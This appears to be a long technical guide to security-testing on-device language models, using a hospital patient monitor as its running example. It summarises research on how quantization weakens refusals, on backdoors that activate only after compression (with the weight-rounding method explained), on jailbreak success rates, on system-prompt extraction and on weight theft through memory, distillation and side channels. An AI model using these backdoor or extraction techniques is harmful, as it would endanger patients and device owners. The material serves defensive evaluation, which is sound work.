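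Some apparent safety failures may be nonsense answers. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model complied with 57% of unsafe requests in its original form and 78% when compressed to 4 bits. But 42% of the 4-bit model's answers were highly repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's. A judge may count an answer as compliance because it contains no refusal, even if it contains nothing useful to an attacker.

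### What comparisons of builds have found

Kadadekar's study is the most useful for choosing a format because it ran the same tests on 51 builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It looked for hidden losses, where refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. Formats whose names begin with Q belong to the GGUF family, which llama.cpp uses, and the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are separate 4-bit methods.

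| Format | Builds | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusals, scored by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus 1 borderline | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The study scored hidden losses differently from the last column, so the figures don't match exactly, but the losses still varied widely among the three 4-bit formats. Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 points in AWQ and 21 in GPTQ, but had no hidden loss in Q4_K_M. The 1-billion-parameter version lost 62 points in AWQ and 68 in GPTQ while its text quality score went up, so a maker who checked only the quality of the summaries would have approved both builds.

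Agnihotri and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 300 unsafe requests. It complied with 14.7% of them in its original form, 11.0% when compressed with AWQ and 19.0% in another 4-bit format. AWQ, which did badly in Kadadekar's tests, was slightly safer than the original here. In the other 4-bit format, the model's compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, although it followed ordinary instructions about as well as the original.

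*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, moderate compression improved resistance to jailbreaks. Another study found that quantization-aware training, which Google and Apple have used for on-device models, weakened safety more than compressing the model after training did. Huang and colleagues, however, recommend this kind of training as a defence, so a maker that uses it should test whether it helps.

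In AQUA-LLM, attacks succeeded far more often against 4-bit models than against the originals. However, Gungor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a new set of attacks for each configuration, so some of the gap may come from differences in the prompts.

On this evidence, compression to 5 bits or more usually has little effect on refusals, while the effect of compression to 4 bits depends heavily on the model and the format. Most of these tests used single English prompts and relied on other language models as judges. They provide little evidence about planted instructions or long conversations.

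### The Secure Operational Efficiency Score

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed a single score for choosing a model for a small device. They tested six models at full precision and at 4 bits and measured refusals on 10 harmful prompts.

| Model | Refusals, full precision | Refusals, 4 bits | Score, full precision | Score, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.028 | 0.474 |
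| Granite 4.1 3B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.375 | 0.619 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.031 | 0.580 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.570 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.976 | 0.726 |

The results do not support the paper's claim that quantization effectively disables a model's guardrails. Refusals rose by one prompt for two models, fell by one prompt for another and stayed level for three. The "full precision" test of Llama used a 4-bit build, so its row compares that build with itself. The paper later attributes Phi-3.5's weakness to the model's architecture rather than to quantization. Ten prompts are also too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

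The score multiplies three benefits and divides by three costs:

score = (accuracy × refusal rate × privacy) / (energy × memory × time per token)

A model can still make up for poor security with strengths elsewhere, even though the score multiplies its components to prevent this. In the paper's results, Phi-3.5 at 4 bits scores higher than Granite at full precision, although it refused only 3 of the 10 harmful prompts and Granite refused 9. Compression raised Phi-3.5's score almost 17-fold, mainly because the model needed less memory and ran faster.

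The score also counts speed twice, because the team estimated energy by multiplying the time per token by 50 watts. They ran the models on an NVIDIA T4, a data-centre graphics chip, through Google's Colab service. Five of the six models were slower in the 4-bit test on this chip, including the Llama build that had not changed. An embedded board with hardware for 4-bit arithmetic could give a different ranking. A maker would do better to set a minimum refusal rate first, and then compare the resource use of the models that meet it.

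### Compressed models that answer harmful requests directly

Some compressed models answer harmful requests even without a jailbreak. For *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) installed seven quantized models on phones and sent each one 50 plainly harmful requests. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe answers to between 86% and 90% of the requests, while Gemma 2, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2 gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 4%.

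The researchers present this as a risk of quantization, but they did not report results for the original models. A model with little safety training might answer such requests at any precision. The finding is useful to a device maker choosing a model whatever the cause, because the quantized builds are the ones that would run on the device.

The team also built a guard, a small text classifier that checks each request before the language model sees it. The guard classified 97.75% of prompts correctly in a test on the team's own collection. On harmful requests from two public collections, some disguised with jailbreaks, it was right about 94% of the time. It added an average of about 135 milliseconds on three phones, which a nurse would hardly notice before a 20-second answer. Even with the guard, up to 18% of requests disguised with one jailbreak method still got unsafe answers.

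The 94% figure covers only harmful requests, so it does not measure how often the guard blocks legitimate ones. In the team's own collection, the guard wrongly blocked 1.6% of acceptable prompts. The rate could be higher on the patient monitor, where nurses have good reason to ask about overdoses or self-harm. The guard would also do little against an instruction planted in the patient's notes if it read only the nurse's question. An evaluator should run the tests with the guard on and off to see how much of the product's security depends on it.

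### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights, or larger parts, that seem to contribute little. Huang and colleagues argue that pruning may damage refusals, since refusals are a small part of what a model does and the weights behind them can look unimportant, but they did not test any pruned models. An evaluator should treat a pruned model as a new build and repeat the tests.

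Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. In AQUA-LLM, attacks succeeded against the tuned 16-bit models 76% or 84% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 52% for the untuned models. The tuned 4-bit models resisted attacks better than the tuned 16-bit ones, but Gungor and colleagues compressed those models before tuning them. A maker that compresses after tuning can't assume it will get the same benefit.

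The monitor's maker can find out which step caused a problem by testing the public model, the tuned model and the tuned 4-bit build on the same prompts. If refusals drop after tuning, a better 4-bit format won't restore them.

### Backdoors that appear only after compression

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only under certain conditions, such as after compression. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so many different original models turn into the same 4-bit model. An attacker can exploit this by training a harmful model and then adjusting its weights, keeping each within the range that rounds to the same value, until the full-precision version behaves well. Compression removes these adjustments, and the harmful behaviour returns.

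*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated such backdoors in classifiers. In 2024 a team led by Kazuki Egashira showed that they also work in language models compressed with simple rounding methods. GGUF formats seemed harder to attack because they choose the scale for a whole block of weights together, so an attacker can't calculate the exact range for each weight. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that estimated ranges are good enough for a single tampered model to carry a backdoor that works in nine GGUF formats.

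The tampered model can look safer than the genuine one before it is compressed. In the team's tests, 10.3% of jailbreaks succeeded against the genuine Llama 3.2 3B. Against the tampered version, none succeeded at full precision, but 75.0% succeeded at 4 bits. The tampered version's score on a general knowledge test was almost the same at both precisions, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the problem.

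A backdoor can also target one narrow task. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tampered with two translation models so that they swapped words for friendly and hostile forces. The models made none of these swaps at full precision, but swapped up to 85% of the terms after compression. The results come from single runs on artificial military messages. A similar backdoor in the monitor could swap "rising" and "falling" in a summary, and a test of refusals would not detect it.

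An attacker can sometimes compromise a model by supplying only an adapter. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an adapter that behaves normally with the full-precision base model but changes selected decisions when the base is compressed. The monitor's maker trained its own adapter, so it is less exposed to this attack than a maker that downloads one.

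A file hash alone may not identify the build. In *AGENTQ* (2026), the same weights on disk produced an unwanted tool call in 10 out of 10 runs when the software loaded them in a 4-bit format, and in none at 16 bits. If the inference software compresses weights as it loads them, the evaluator has to record that setting as well as the hash.

Several checks help to find or prevent these backdoors:

- The maker can download the original model from its publisher and compress it in-house. This rules out tampering by someone who re-uploads compressed files, but not by the publisher.
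- The evaluator can test both builds on the device's most safety-critical outputs. For the monitor, these include drug names, numbers, units and the direction of a trend.
- The evaluator can compress the model in a second format and look for differences. In tests by Dardini and colleagues, one translation backdoor designed for 8 bits still swapped 46% of terms in one 4-bit format but only 5% in two others.
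- The maker can add a little random noise to the weights before compressing them. In Egashira and colleagues' tests this restored the original level of security in generated code, but the right amount of noise differed between models, and too much made the model worse at its job.

Testing the shipped build is the most important of these checks, but it can still miss a backdoor that also needs a rare phrase to activate.

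### Comparing two builds prompt by prompt

In a paired test, the evaluator gives both builds the same prompts and compares their answers to each. The system prompt, prompt template, decoding settings and answer limit must also be the same. Otherwise, the comparison measures those differences as well as the effect of compression.

Suppose the evaluator sends 200 attacks to the monitor's tuned model at 16 bits and at 4 bits.

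| | 4-bit build resists | 4-bit build fails |
|---|---|---|
| **16-bit build resists** | 168 | 12 |
| **16-bit build fails** | 8 | 12 |

The 16-bit build fails 20 times and the 4-bit build 24 times, so the attack success rate rises only from 10% to 12%. But the table shows that compression changed the outcome of 20 attacks, adding 12 failures and removing eight. The evaluator should read the 12 new failures closely. If they all involve alarm limits, the maker has a serious problem that the small change in the total would have hidden. The confidence intervals, which the evaluator sets along with the sample size, help determine whether the total has really changed.

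Li and colleagues recommend a similar audit for adapters. It compares each decision with the correct answer and flags any group of inputs where compression adds more errors than the maker will accept. For the monitor, the groups could be admission forms, scanned labels and sensor names. The maker should repeat the audit whenever it changes the compression settings.

The evaluator must also score both builds the same way. In Kadadekar's study, phrase matching and a judge model gave refusal rates that differed by up to 65 percentage points for the same build.

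Testers should also develop some of their attacks on the 4-bit build. Agnihotri and colleagues used a computer search to find added text that affected a model's original and 4-bit builds differently. The 4-bit build already complied with 8 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the original did, and the added text widened the gap to nearly 14 points. The effect was modest, but an attacker who owns the device can run such a search on the exact build it contains.

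### Running the tests on the device itself

The same model file can give different answers on different chips. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order or round intermediate results differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. Some accelerators also need the weights in their own format, so the maker's software converts the model again before it runs.

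*SecuDevSLM* is a test framework that runs entirely on the phone. Its 27 attack templates cover 15 threat categories, including jailbreaks and attempts to make a model state falsehoods. It creates the attacks and checks the answers without an outside language model, which avoids the cost of online services and keeps test data on the device. The researchers used it to run tens of thousands of attack rounds against 58 small models on Android and iOS.

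Answers to jailbreaks varied 56% more on Android than on iOS. For models with less varied training data, attacks succeeded 85% of the time on Android and 10% on iOS. A comparison of whole platforms can't show whether the chip, the inference software or the model build caused these differences, but they are still a good reason not to apply results from one platform to another.

The 16-bit version of the monitor's model needs 6 GB for the weights alone and may not fit in the device's memory. If the evaluator ran that version on a workstation and the 4-bit version on the monitor, any difference in results could come from the compression or the hardware. The evaluator can separate the two effects by also running the 4-bit version on the workstation.

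| Build | Where it runs | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Workstation | How the tuned model behaves before compression |
| 4-bit | Workstation | The effect of compression on the same hardware |
| 4-bit | Monitor's accelerator | The effect of the device's chip and software on the same build |
| 4-bit | Monitor's main processor | Whether answers change if the accelerator is unavailable |

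The last run matters if the inference software switches to the main processor when the accelerator is busy or doesn't support an operation. An attacker who could force that switch might get the weaker of the two behaviours. For every prompt where the outcome differs, the evaluator should record the chip, the driver and software versions, both answers and the first token where they differ. At 20 seconds per answer, 200 prompts take about 67 minutes on the monitor's accelerator, not counting input processing, and may take longer on its main processor. The evaluator should compare the monitor's results with the pass mark and use the workstation results to help explain them.

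## Testing whether the model or its secrets can be copied

An attacker who wants the monitor's adapter can try to read the file from storage or an update package, read the weights from memory while the model runs, train an imitation on the model's answers, or work out the weights from side channels. The effort rises steeply from the first method to the last, so the evaluator should test them in that order.

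### What each route costs on the monitor

An attacker who can read the monitor's storage chip at 30 MB per second can copy the 1.5 GB model in 50 seconds, not counting the time needed to open the case and get access to the chip. An attacker who can't reach the file could instead train an imitation on the model's answers. If a good general imitation needs 100 million tokens of answers, one monitor generating 10 tokens per second would take about 116 days to produce them. Copying the file would be quicker even if getting access to the chip took a month, and it would produce an exact copy.

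| Route | Time on the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 50 seconds, once the attacker can read the chip | Exact copy |
| Memory | About the same at the same reading speed, once the attacker has access | Exact copy |
| Imitating one task | 2.3 days for 10,000 answers of 200 tokens | Approximate copy of one skill |
| Imitating the whole model | 116 days for 100 million tokens | Approximate copy |
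| Side channels | 28,500 years of computing for 3 billion weights at 5 minutes each | Exact weights, in theory |

The last row uses a rate from *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023), which attacked a small vision network. Nobody has shown that the rate applies to a language model.

If anyone can download the adapter in an unencrypted update, the maker should fix that before paying for weeks of electromagnetic measurements. The evaluator then retests that route before trying the next one. The home assistant's weights don't need to be tested for copying because they are public, but its system prompt and stored recordings do.

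### Reading the file from storage or an update

The update package is the best place to start because an attacker may not need a device to get it. The evaluator has the original files, so they can take short random pieces of the adapter and search the package for them. They then search a full copy of a unit's storage in the same way, including old updates, temporary files and crash reports, which may hold a decrypted copy even if the maker encrypts the main file. Any match fails the test unless it is with the public base model. The result belongs in the report even if the AI standard the maker follows doesn't cover file theft.

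App makers have often left their models unprotected. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes two early surveys of phone apps. In the first, from 2019, researchers extracted 211 models from 16,500 apps. Only 39.2% of the models were obfuscated, meaning made deliberately hard to interpret, and only 19.2% were encrypted. The second found that 34% to 76% of models had no protection, depending on the app store.

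Nayan and colleagues then applied the second survey's method to about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards. They could read 48.81% of the models they found, or 33.83% after removing duplicates, and the share rose over the period. These apps date from before small language models were common on phones, so the percentages may not apply to current products, but they show that makers who know about the problem still need to check the files they ship.

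A copied file isn't always usable. *SoK*, a later review of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), points out that custom encryption and unusual software can make it hard to identify a model and rebuild it completely. A monitor that stores a standard GGUF file for llama.cpp lacks this protection, because the attacker can load the file on any computer.

### Reading the weights from memory

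Encrypting a model file protects it only until the inference software decrypts it into memory. Nayan and colleagues describe a tool that had extracted models from memory despite three layers of encryption, but when they tried it on ten encrypted models, they recovered no complete model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others never ran the model because the testers lacked a local phone number or bank account.

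The monitor's model runs whenever someone opens a summary, so an attacker wouldn't need a phone number or bank account to run it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider attacks on a running model practical when attackers use their own device, but harder on someone else's. A failed attempt on a few phone apps is therefore weak evidence that a monitor on an attacker's workbench is safe.

An attacker may be able to use the model without extracting it. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a tool called DeMistify writes scripts that run a model through the app's own code, and it reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. The evaluator should also test for the equivalent on the monitor, which would be a program that calls the inference software directly, without the maker's system prompt or filters.

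The evaluator runs the memory tests first with the access of an ordinary local program, then with full control of the operating system, and finally by reading the memory chips at a workbench. At each level, the evaluator copies the memory while the model loads, while it answers and a few minutes after it has finished, and searches the copies for pieces of the adapter. Short pieces work best because inference software may rearrange the weights to suit the processor.

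### Imitating the model by asking it questions

An attacker can imitate a model by collecting its answers to many questions and training another model to give the same answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 attack on simple models. By 2024, researchers could recover part of the weights of commercial language models using only queries.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much of the model they want to copy. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that early methods needed millions of queries, while newer ones choose queries that reveal more. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares attacks with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At 200 tokens per answer, the monitor could respond to these in 33 minutes, 5.6 hours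 and 2.3 days. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) reports that well-structured queries can recover a substantial part of a quantized model's behaviour within a small budget. The 116-day estimate therefore applies only to an attacker who wants to imitate the model broadly.

The query limits that protect cloud models offer little protection on a device, because the maker can't see the queries or block an account. An attacker who controls the software can remove a limit or reset its counter, and one who buys ten monitors can collect 100 million tokens in less than 12 days. A strict limit could also stop nurses from getting summaries. Nayan and colleagues note that thousands of queries would noticeably increase a device's power use. That might expose someone secretly using another person's device, but an attacker who owns the monitor can plug it in, and generating 100 million tokens takes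 only about 14 kilowatt-hours.

Imitation still matters in several situations:

- The maker has protected the file and memory well, so asking questions is the easiest remaining route.
- The attacker can use the device but can't open it without someone noticing, as with a monitor on loan from a hospital.
- The device sends difficult questions to a larger cloud model, which the attacker could imitate through the device. Limits on the server do help here.
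- The copy could hurt people. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that copying a medical model through harmless questions can transfer its skills but not its safety training.

An evaluator can shorten the 116-day test by collecting 1,000 answers, training the public base model on them and scoring the imitation on notes it hasn't seen. Suppose clinicians give the base model's summaries 60 points out of 100, the monitor's 80 and the imitation's 70. An attacker could then gain half the benefit of the private tuning with 5.6 hours of questions. Repeating the test with 100 answers shows how quickly the imitation improves with more answers.

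### Working out the weights from side channels

A chip's electromagnetic emission depends slightly on the numbers it processes. To find a secret weight, an attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records the emission each time. They then predict how each possible value of the weight would affect the emission. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but the attacker has to repeat the calculation for every weight they want.

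In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues used this method to recover weights from a vision network on two NVIDIA Jetson boards. Recording took one day on the newer board and ten days on the older one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) puts the total for the older board at about 15 million recordings. Each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate, although the work could be split across many computers.

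Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) later improved the method in *Kraken*, which attacks tensor cores, the parts of a graphics chip that speed up the arithmetic in language models. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny vision network on a Jetson Orin Nano, using far fewer recordings than *BarraCUDA* needed.

The evidence for language models is much weaker. *Kraken* also tested a desktop graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, with an antenna a metre away on the other side of a pane of glass. After 2 million recordings, the attack narrowed down the values of individual weights, but only by assuming that the seven weights before each one were already known. The paper concludes that the long-range attack is not yet practical and that extracting a whole model remains difficult. One obstacle is that each token becomes a fixed list of numbers before the main arithmetic starts,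 so the attacker can't choose those numbers freely. Zhao and colleagues also consider full recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

Horvath and colleagues point out that an adapter is a smaller target, because an attacker who already has the public base model needs only the extra weights. If the monitor's adapter had 10 million weights and each took five minutes, the calculation would take 95 years on one computer or about five weeks on a thousand. The five-minute rate again comes from vision networks, but the estimate shows why the size of the full model is not a complete defence.

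A model's design is easier to learn than its weights. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) distinguished 15 vision networks by the emissions of a Jetson Nano. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes LLM-FIN, which identifies a language model's family from its memory use on the device. Knowing the family would reveal little about the monitor if its documentation already names the base model.

For most makers, a leakage test makes more sense than an attempt to extract every weight. The evaluator records many runs with one fixed value, such as a particular weight, and many with random values in its place. At each moment in the recordings, they calculate:

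t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(variance₁ / n₁ + variance₂ / n₂)

A t-value above 4.5 or below −4.5 is the usual sign of a leak. If the means are 10.2 and 10.0 and both variances are 1, then 2,000 recordings in each group give t = 6.3, while 500 in each give only 3.2. The report should state the number of recordings, since a test with too few can miss a real leak. A detectable leak doesn't prove that anyone can recover the weights.

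### Side channels that reveal conversations

Researchers have had more success recovering a language model's words than its weights. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed an electromagnetic probe against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5 running a 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B. When the model produced one of 50 words related to health or privacy, they identified it 97.2% of the time. For words they had not recorded in advance, the correct token was among their top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 possible tokens, 67% of the time.

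They achieved this in favourable conditions. They collected 2,415 recordings of each of the 50 words, fixed the processor's speed and used a timing signal to line up the recordings. The word was always the second token of a two-token answer. But an attacker may not need such accuracy, because even a wrong guess can reveal that the conversation is about health. On a hospital ward, someone who could hide a probe inside the monitor could probably hide a camera facing the screen instead. The risk is greater for a device that has no screen or handles secrets in a public place.

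A local program can sometimes do the same without special equipment. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) exploit the step that converts each token number back into text. The software looks up the number in a table, and the lookup leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. A program with no special permissions can measure these traces and reconstruct much of the answer. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a cache attack that targets an earlier lookup and also reveals the user's input.

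Weiss and colleagues tested laptops and desktops whose processors can run two programs on one core at the same time. Many embedded processors lack this feature, so the evaluator should check for it first. If the monitor's processor has it, the maker could reserve a core for the model while the model is answering.

### System prompts, tuning data and leftover user data

The evaluator should first look for the system prompt as plain text in the firmware, the model file and memory. If it is readable there, attackers don't need to persuade the model to reveal it. Otherwise, the evaluator should try to extract it through conversation. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that reconstructed complex prompts after limited interaction. The score should count the rules whose meaning the attacker learns, because a paraphrase can be as useful as an exact copy. For example, an attack that reveals 14 of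 the 20 clinical rules in the monitor's prompt scores 14 out of 20. Whatever the score, a maker should never put a password in the prompt.

Private tuning data can leak because models memorise some of the text they learn from. Zhao and colleagues report that models are most likely to memorise rare or unusually formatted text, including email addresses and phone numbers. A low average rate of memorisation can therefore hide a serious leak about one patient.

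To test for this, the maker can add the records of 50 invented patients to the tuning data and leave out 50 similar records. The evaluator gives the tuned model the beginning of each record and counts how often it completes the patient's phone number correctly. If the model completes 12 numbers from the first group and none from the second, it has memorised part of the tuning data. If the maker has already tuned the model, the evaluator can instead use rare phrases from the real notes, with the hospitals' permission, and compare the answers with those of the public base model. The evaluator should run the test without the monitor's filters, since an attacker with a copy of the adapter wouldn't use them.

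User data can remain in the key-value cache after a conversation ends. Some inference software also saves this cache to storage so that a repeated prompt starts faster. The test for the monitor is as follows:

1. Enter a unique made-up phrase in the notes of a test patient and ask for a summary.
2. Discharge the patient, admit another and try to get the model to repeat the phrase.
3. Search memory, storage, logs and crash reports for the phrase, both as text and as token numbers.
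4. Load any saved cache into the inference software and ask the model about the first patient.
5. Repeat the search after a restart and after a factory reset.

The fourth step is needed because the cache holds the model's intermediate results, so a text search won't find the phrase there. The factory reset matters most for the home assistant, whose owner may sell it with months of calendar entries still stored on it.

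An adapter file can also hold user data if the device keeps training it. The monitor isn't supposed to do this, and the evaluator can check by comparing the adapter's hash before and after a week of simulated use. If a product learns from its users, the adapter file needs the same protection as their other data, and the evaluator should repeat the invented-patient test on it.

### Encryption and trusted execution environments

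Each of the main technical defences blocks some routes and leaves others open.

| Defence | Reading storage | Reading memory with control of the operating system | Reading the memory chips | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file, with the key in hardware | Blocks it | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Encrypted file, with the whole model in TrustZone | Blocks it | Blocks it | No protection unless the hardware encrypts memory | No protection |
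| Encrypted file, with disguised weights outside the protected area | Blocks it | Weak against recent attacks | Weak against recent attacks | No protection |

Encryption is worth using because decryption takes so little time. Wang and colleagues decrypted about 8 GB of weights in 0.9 seconds on the test board in *TZ-LLM*. At that rate, the monitor's 1.5 GB would take less than 0.2 seconds. The key is usually the weak point. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier research that found keys inside the same app packages as the models they protected. A key that never leaves the chip is much harder to steal, although an attacker might use fault injection to get past the check that guards it.

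The evaluator can test whether each device has its own key by moving the encrypted storage from one monitor to another. If the second monitor can load the model, the two units probably share a key, and anyone who extracts it can decrypt the files from the whole product line. A certificate for the chip can support the maker's claim that the key is safe, but it doesn't show that the maker used the chip correctly.

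Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment also protects the decrypted weights from the operating system. The *TZ-LLM* prototype ran four models this way on a board with 16 GB of memory. One, with 3 billion parameters, took up 3.3 GB at 8 bits, more than twice as much as the monitor's model. A simple version of the design delayed the start of an answer from an 8-billion-parameter model by 11.6 seconds, mostly because it had to set aside protected memory and load the weights each time. The finished prototype overlaps these steps with the computation.

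The prototype's 5% to 28% delay is relative to an unprotected setup that also loaded its weights from storage for each request. Wang and colleagues reported larger overheads of 2.5 to 3.7 times on chats with short prompts, but 8% to 21% on summaries and phone tasks, when the comparison was a setup that kept all its weights in ordinary memory. The monitor reads long notes, so its work is closer to the summaries and phone tasks. Other software on the board ran up to 6.7% slower while the model was processing its input. A maker should confirm that this slowdown can't affect the monitor's alarms.

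The prototype doesn't protect against someone who reads the memory chips directly, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks and existing side channels from their threat model. An attacker with physical access may therefore still be able to copy the model or its secrets from a product whose maker truthfully says that the model runs in TrustZone.

### Disguising the weights on an ordinary accelerator

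Some designs keep only light calculations in the protected area and leave the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator. Before sending weights to the accelerator, the protected software disguises them by shuffling and rescaling columns or by adding a mask. It then removes the effect of the disguise from the result. This saves protected memory, but Wang and colleagues note that many such schemes don't work with quantized models.

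*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness that several of these schemes share. Suppose a column of the private model contains the weights 3 and 4, and the disguise multiplies them by 2 to give 6 and 8. The ratio between the weights stays the same, so if the public base model has a column with 3.1 and 3.9, the attacker can match the two columns and undo the scaling. Masks are harder to remove, but because the disguise changes regularly, an attacker can compare several versions to separate the mask from the weights.

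The attacker then briefly trains the recovered model on no more than 1% of the original training data. On average, the resulting copies were 1.45 times as accurate as models that the researchers trained from the public base without the disguised weights. With full access to the original weights, the figure was 1.46, so the disguise had almost no effect. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were classifying text or images rather than writing summaries. Even so, the attack suits the monitor well because the monitor's model is also a tuned version of a public one.

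Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes the columns. Copies made from weights disguised this way were no more accurate on average than models trained without them. However, they tested the disguise only against their existing attack and don't claim that it would resist an attack designed for it. An evaluator should ask which scheme a product uses and try the known attacks on it, using the public base model.

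Obfuscating the model file can slow down an attacker, but the maker shouldn't rely on it as the main protection for patient data. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe ModelObfuscator, a tool that renames parts of a model, hides its parameters and adds extra layers, and they report that later research found it still vulnerable.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or answers that helps its owner recognise a copy. Huang, Zheng and colleagues class watermarking as a defence used after a theft, when the owner suspects that someone is using the model without permission. Watermarking doesn't stop the copying or protect patient information in the adapter. The owner also has to find the copy first, which is difficult if a competitor uses it only internally.

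The evaluator should check that the mark is still detectable after 4-bit compression, further tuning and imitation. They should also run the detector on the public base model and on unrelated models, since a mark that appears in those is not evidence of copying. On the monitor, the mark must not alter clinical answers. A response to a meaningless phrase that never appears in medical notes would be safer than a distinctive false fact about a drug, which a nurse could come across.

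### Should a maker assume that the weights are public?

There is a good case for treating any weights on a customer's device as public, and so for putting nothing there that the maker wouldn't be willing to publish. Every monitor of the same version contains the same adapter, so one successful attacker can share it with everyone. The maker can't recall the copy, and an attacker who fails today can keep the device and try again with better methods. *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* show how quickly those methods can improve, and the attack by Zhou and colleagues defeated several schemes that had appeared at leading conferences.

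Some makers reasonably reply that they only need to make copying more expensive than it is worth. A competitor that needs a laboratory and six months to copy an adapter may prefer to tune its own model, and the adapter may be out of date by the time the attack succeeds. Nayan and colleagues found that even ordinary encryption is highly effective against large-scale extraction from apps. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no public report of anyone stealing an on-device language model's weights through side channels.

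The level of protection should depend on the asset. Making copying harder is a sensible goal for protecting the commercial value of the monitor's tuning, and encryption with a separate key for each device is probably worth having even without a trusted execution environment. Patient information stays sensitive after the next model comes out, so the maker should remove identifying details before tuning and test the adapter as if attackers already had it. For safety, the maker also needs to redesign any alarm-limit checks that work only while the system prompt or weights remain secret.

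## Testing for tampering, software flaws and resource exhaustion

An attacker can harm the patient by changing the monitor's files, crashing its software or overloading its model, whereas copying its adapter leaves the monitor working as before. Replacing a file is often the easiest of these attacks, so the evaluator should test for it first.

### Replaced and altered files

Signed boot and signed updates both use digital signatures. The maker computes a hash of the software and signs the hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. In signed boot, code built into the chip checks the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system is running. In a signed update, the installer checks the package before accepting it.

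A model file can escape both checks. It is often stored outside the signed system image because it is large and the maker may want to update it separately. The installer checks the file when it arrives, but if nothing checks it again, anyone who can later write to that storage can replace the model, and the monitor will still start normally. The adapter, the system prompt and the settings that hold the permitted range of alarm limits may have the same weakness.

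Huckelberry and colleagues gave tampering with model updates the joint-highest severity score. Among physical attacks, they gave the highest score to rewriting a device's memory through a physical connection.

Attackers have tampered with public model files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a Windows remote-control program after the last block of weights. They later changed the prompt template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. The Windows program wouldn't run on the monitor, but a maker who inspected the template before the change would have found nothing wrong. The maker should therefore record the hash of the file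 it inspected and build only from that file.

The evaluator makes each change in the table on a test unit and tries to get the monitor to use the result.

| Change | Defence that should stop it |
|---|---|
| One byte of the weights or adapter | Signature over the whole file |
| A new prompt template, or extra data at the end of the file | Signature over the whole file; a check of the weights alone misses both |
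| System prompt, temperature or permitted alarm range | Signature over the settings |
| A different file, swapped in just after the check | Checking each block of the file as the software reads it |
| A genuine adapter from another release | Signed list of the files that belong together |
| A genuine older release | Version counter in protected hardware |

The fourth change matters because some inference software reads parts of the model from storage only when it needs them, so a single check at startup doesn't cover what it reads later.

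The evaluator also records how the monitor responds. It should switch off the summaries, alert the nurse and keep the alarms working. If it does not start at all, an attacker can disable patient monitoring by changing one byte. Hashing the 1.5 GB model at 300 MB per second takes five seconds, so the alarms should start without waiting for the check.

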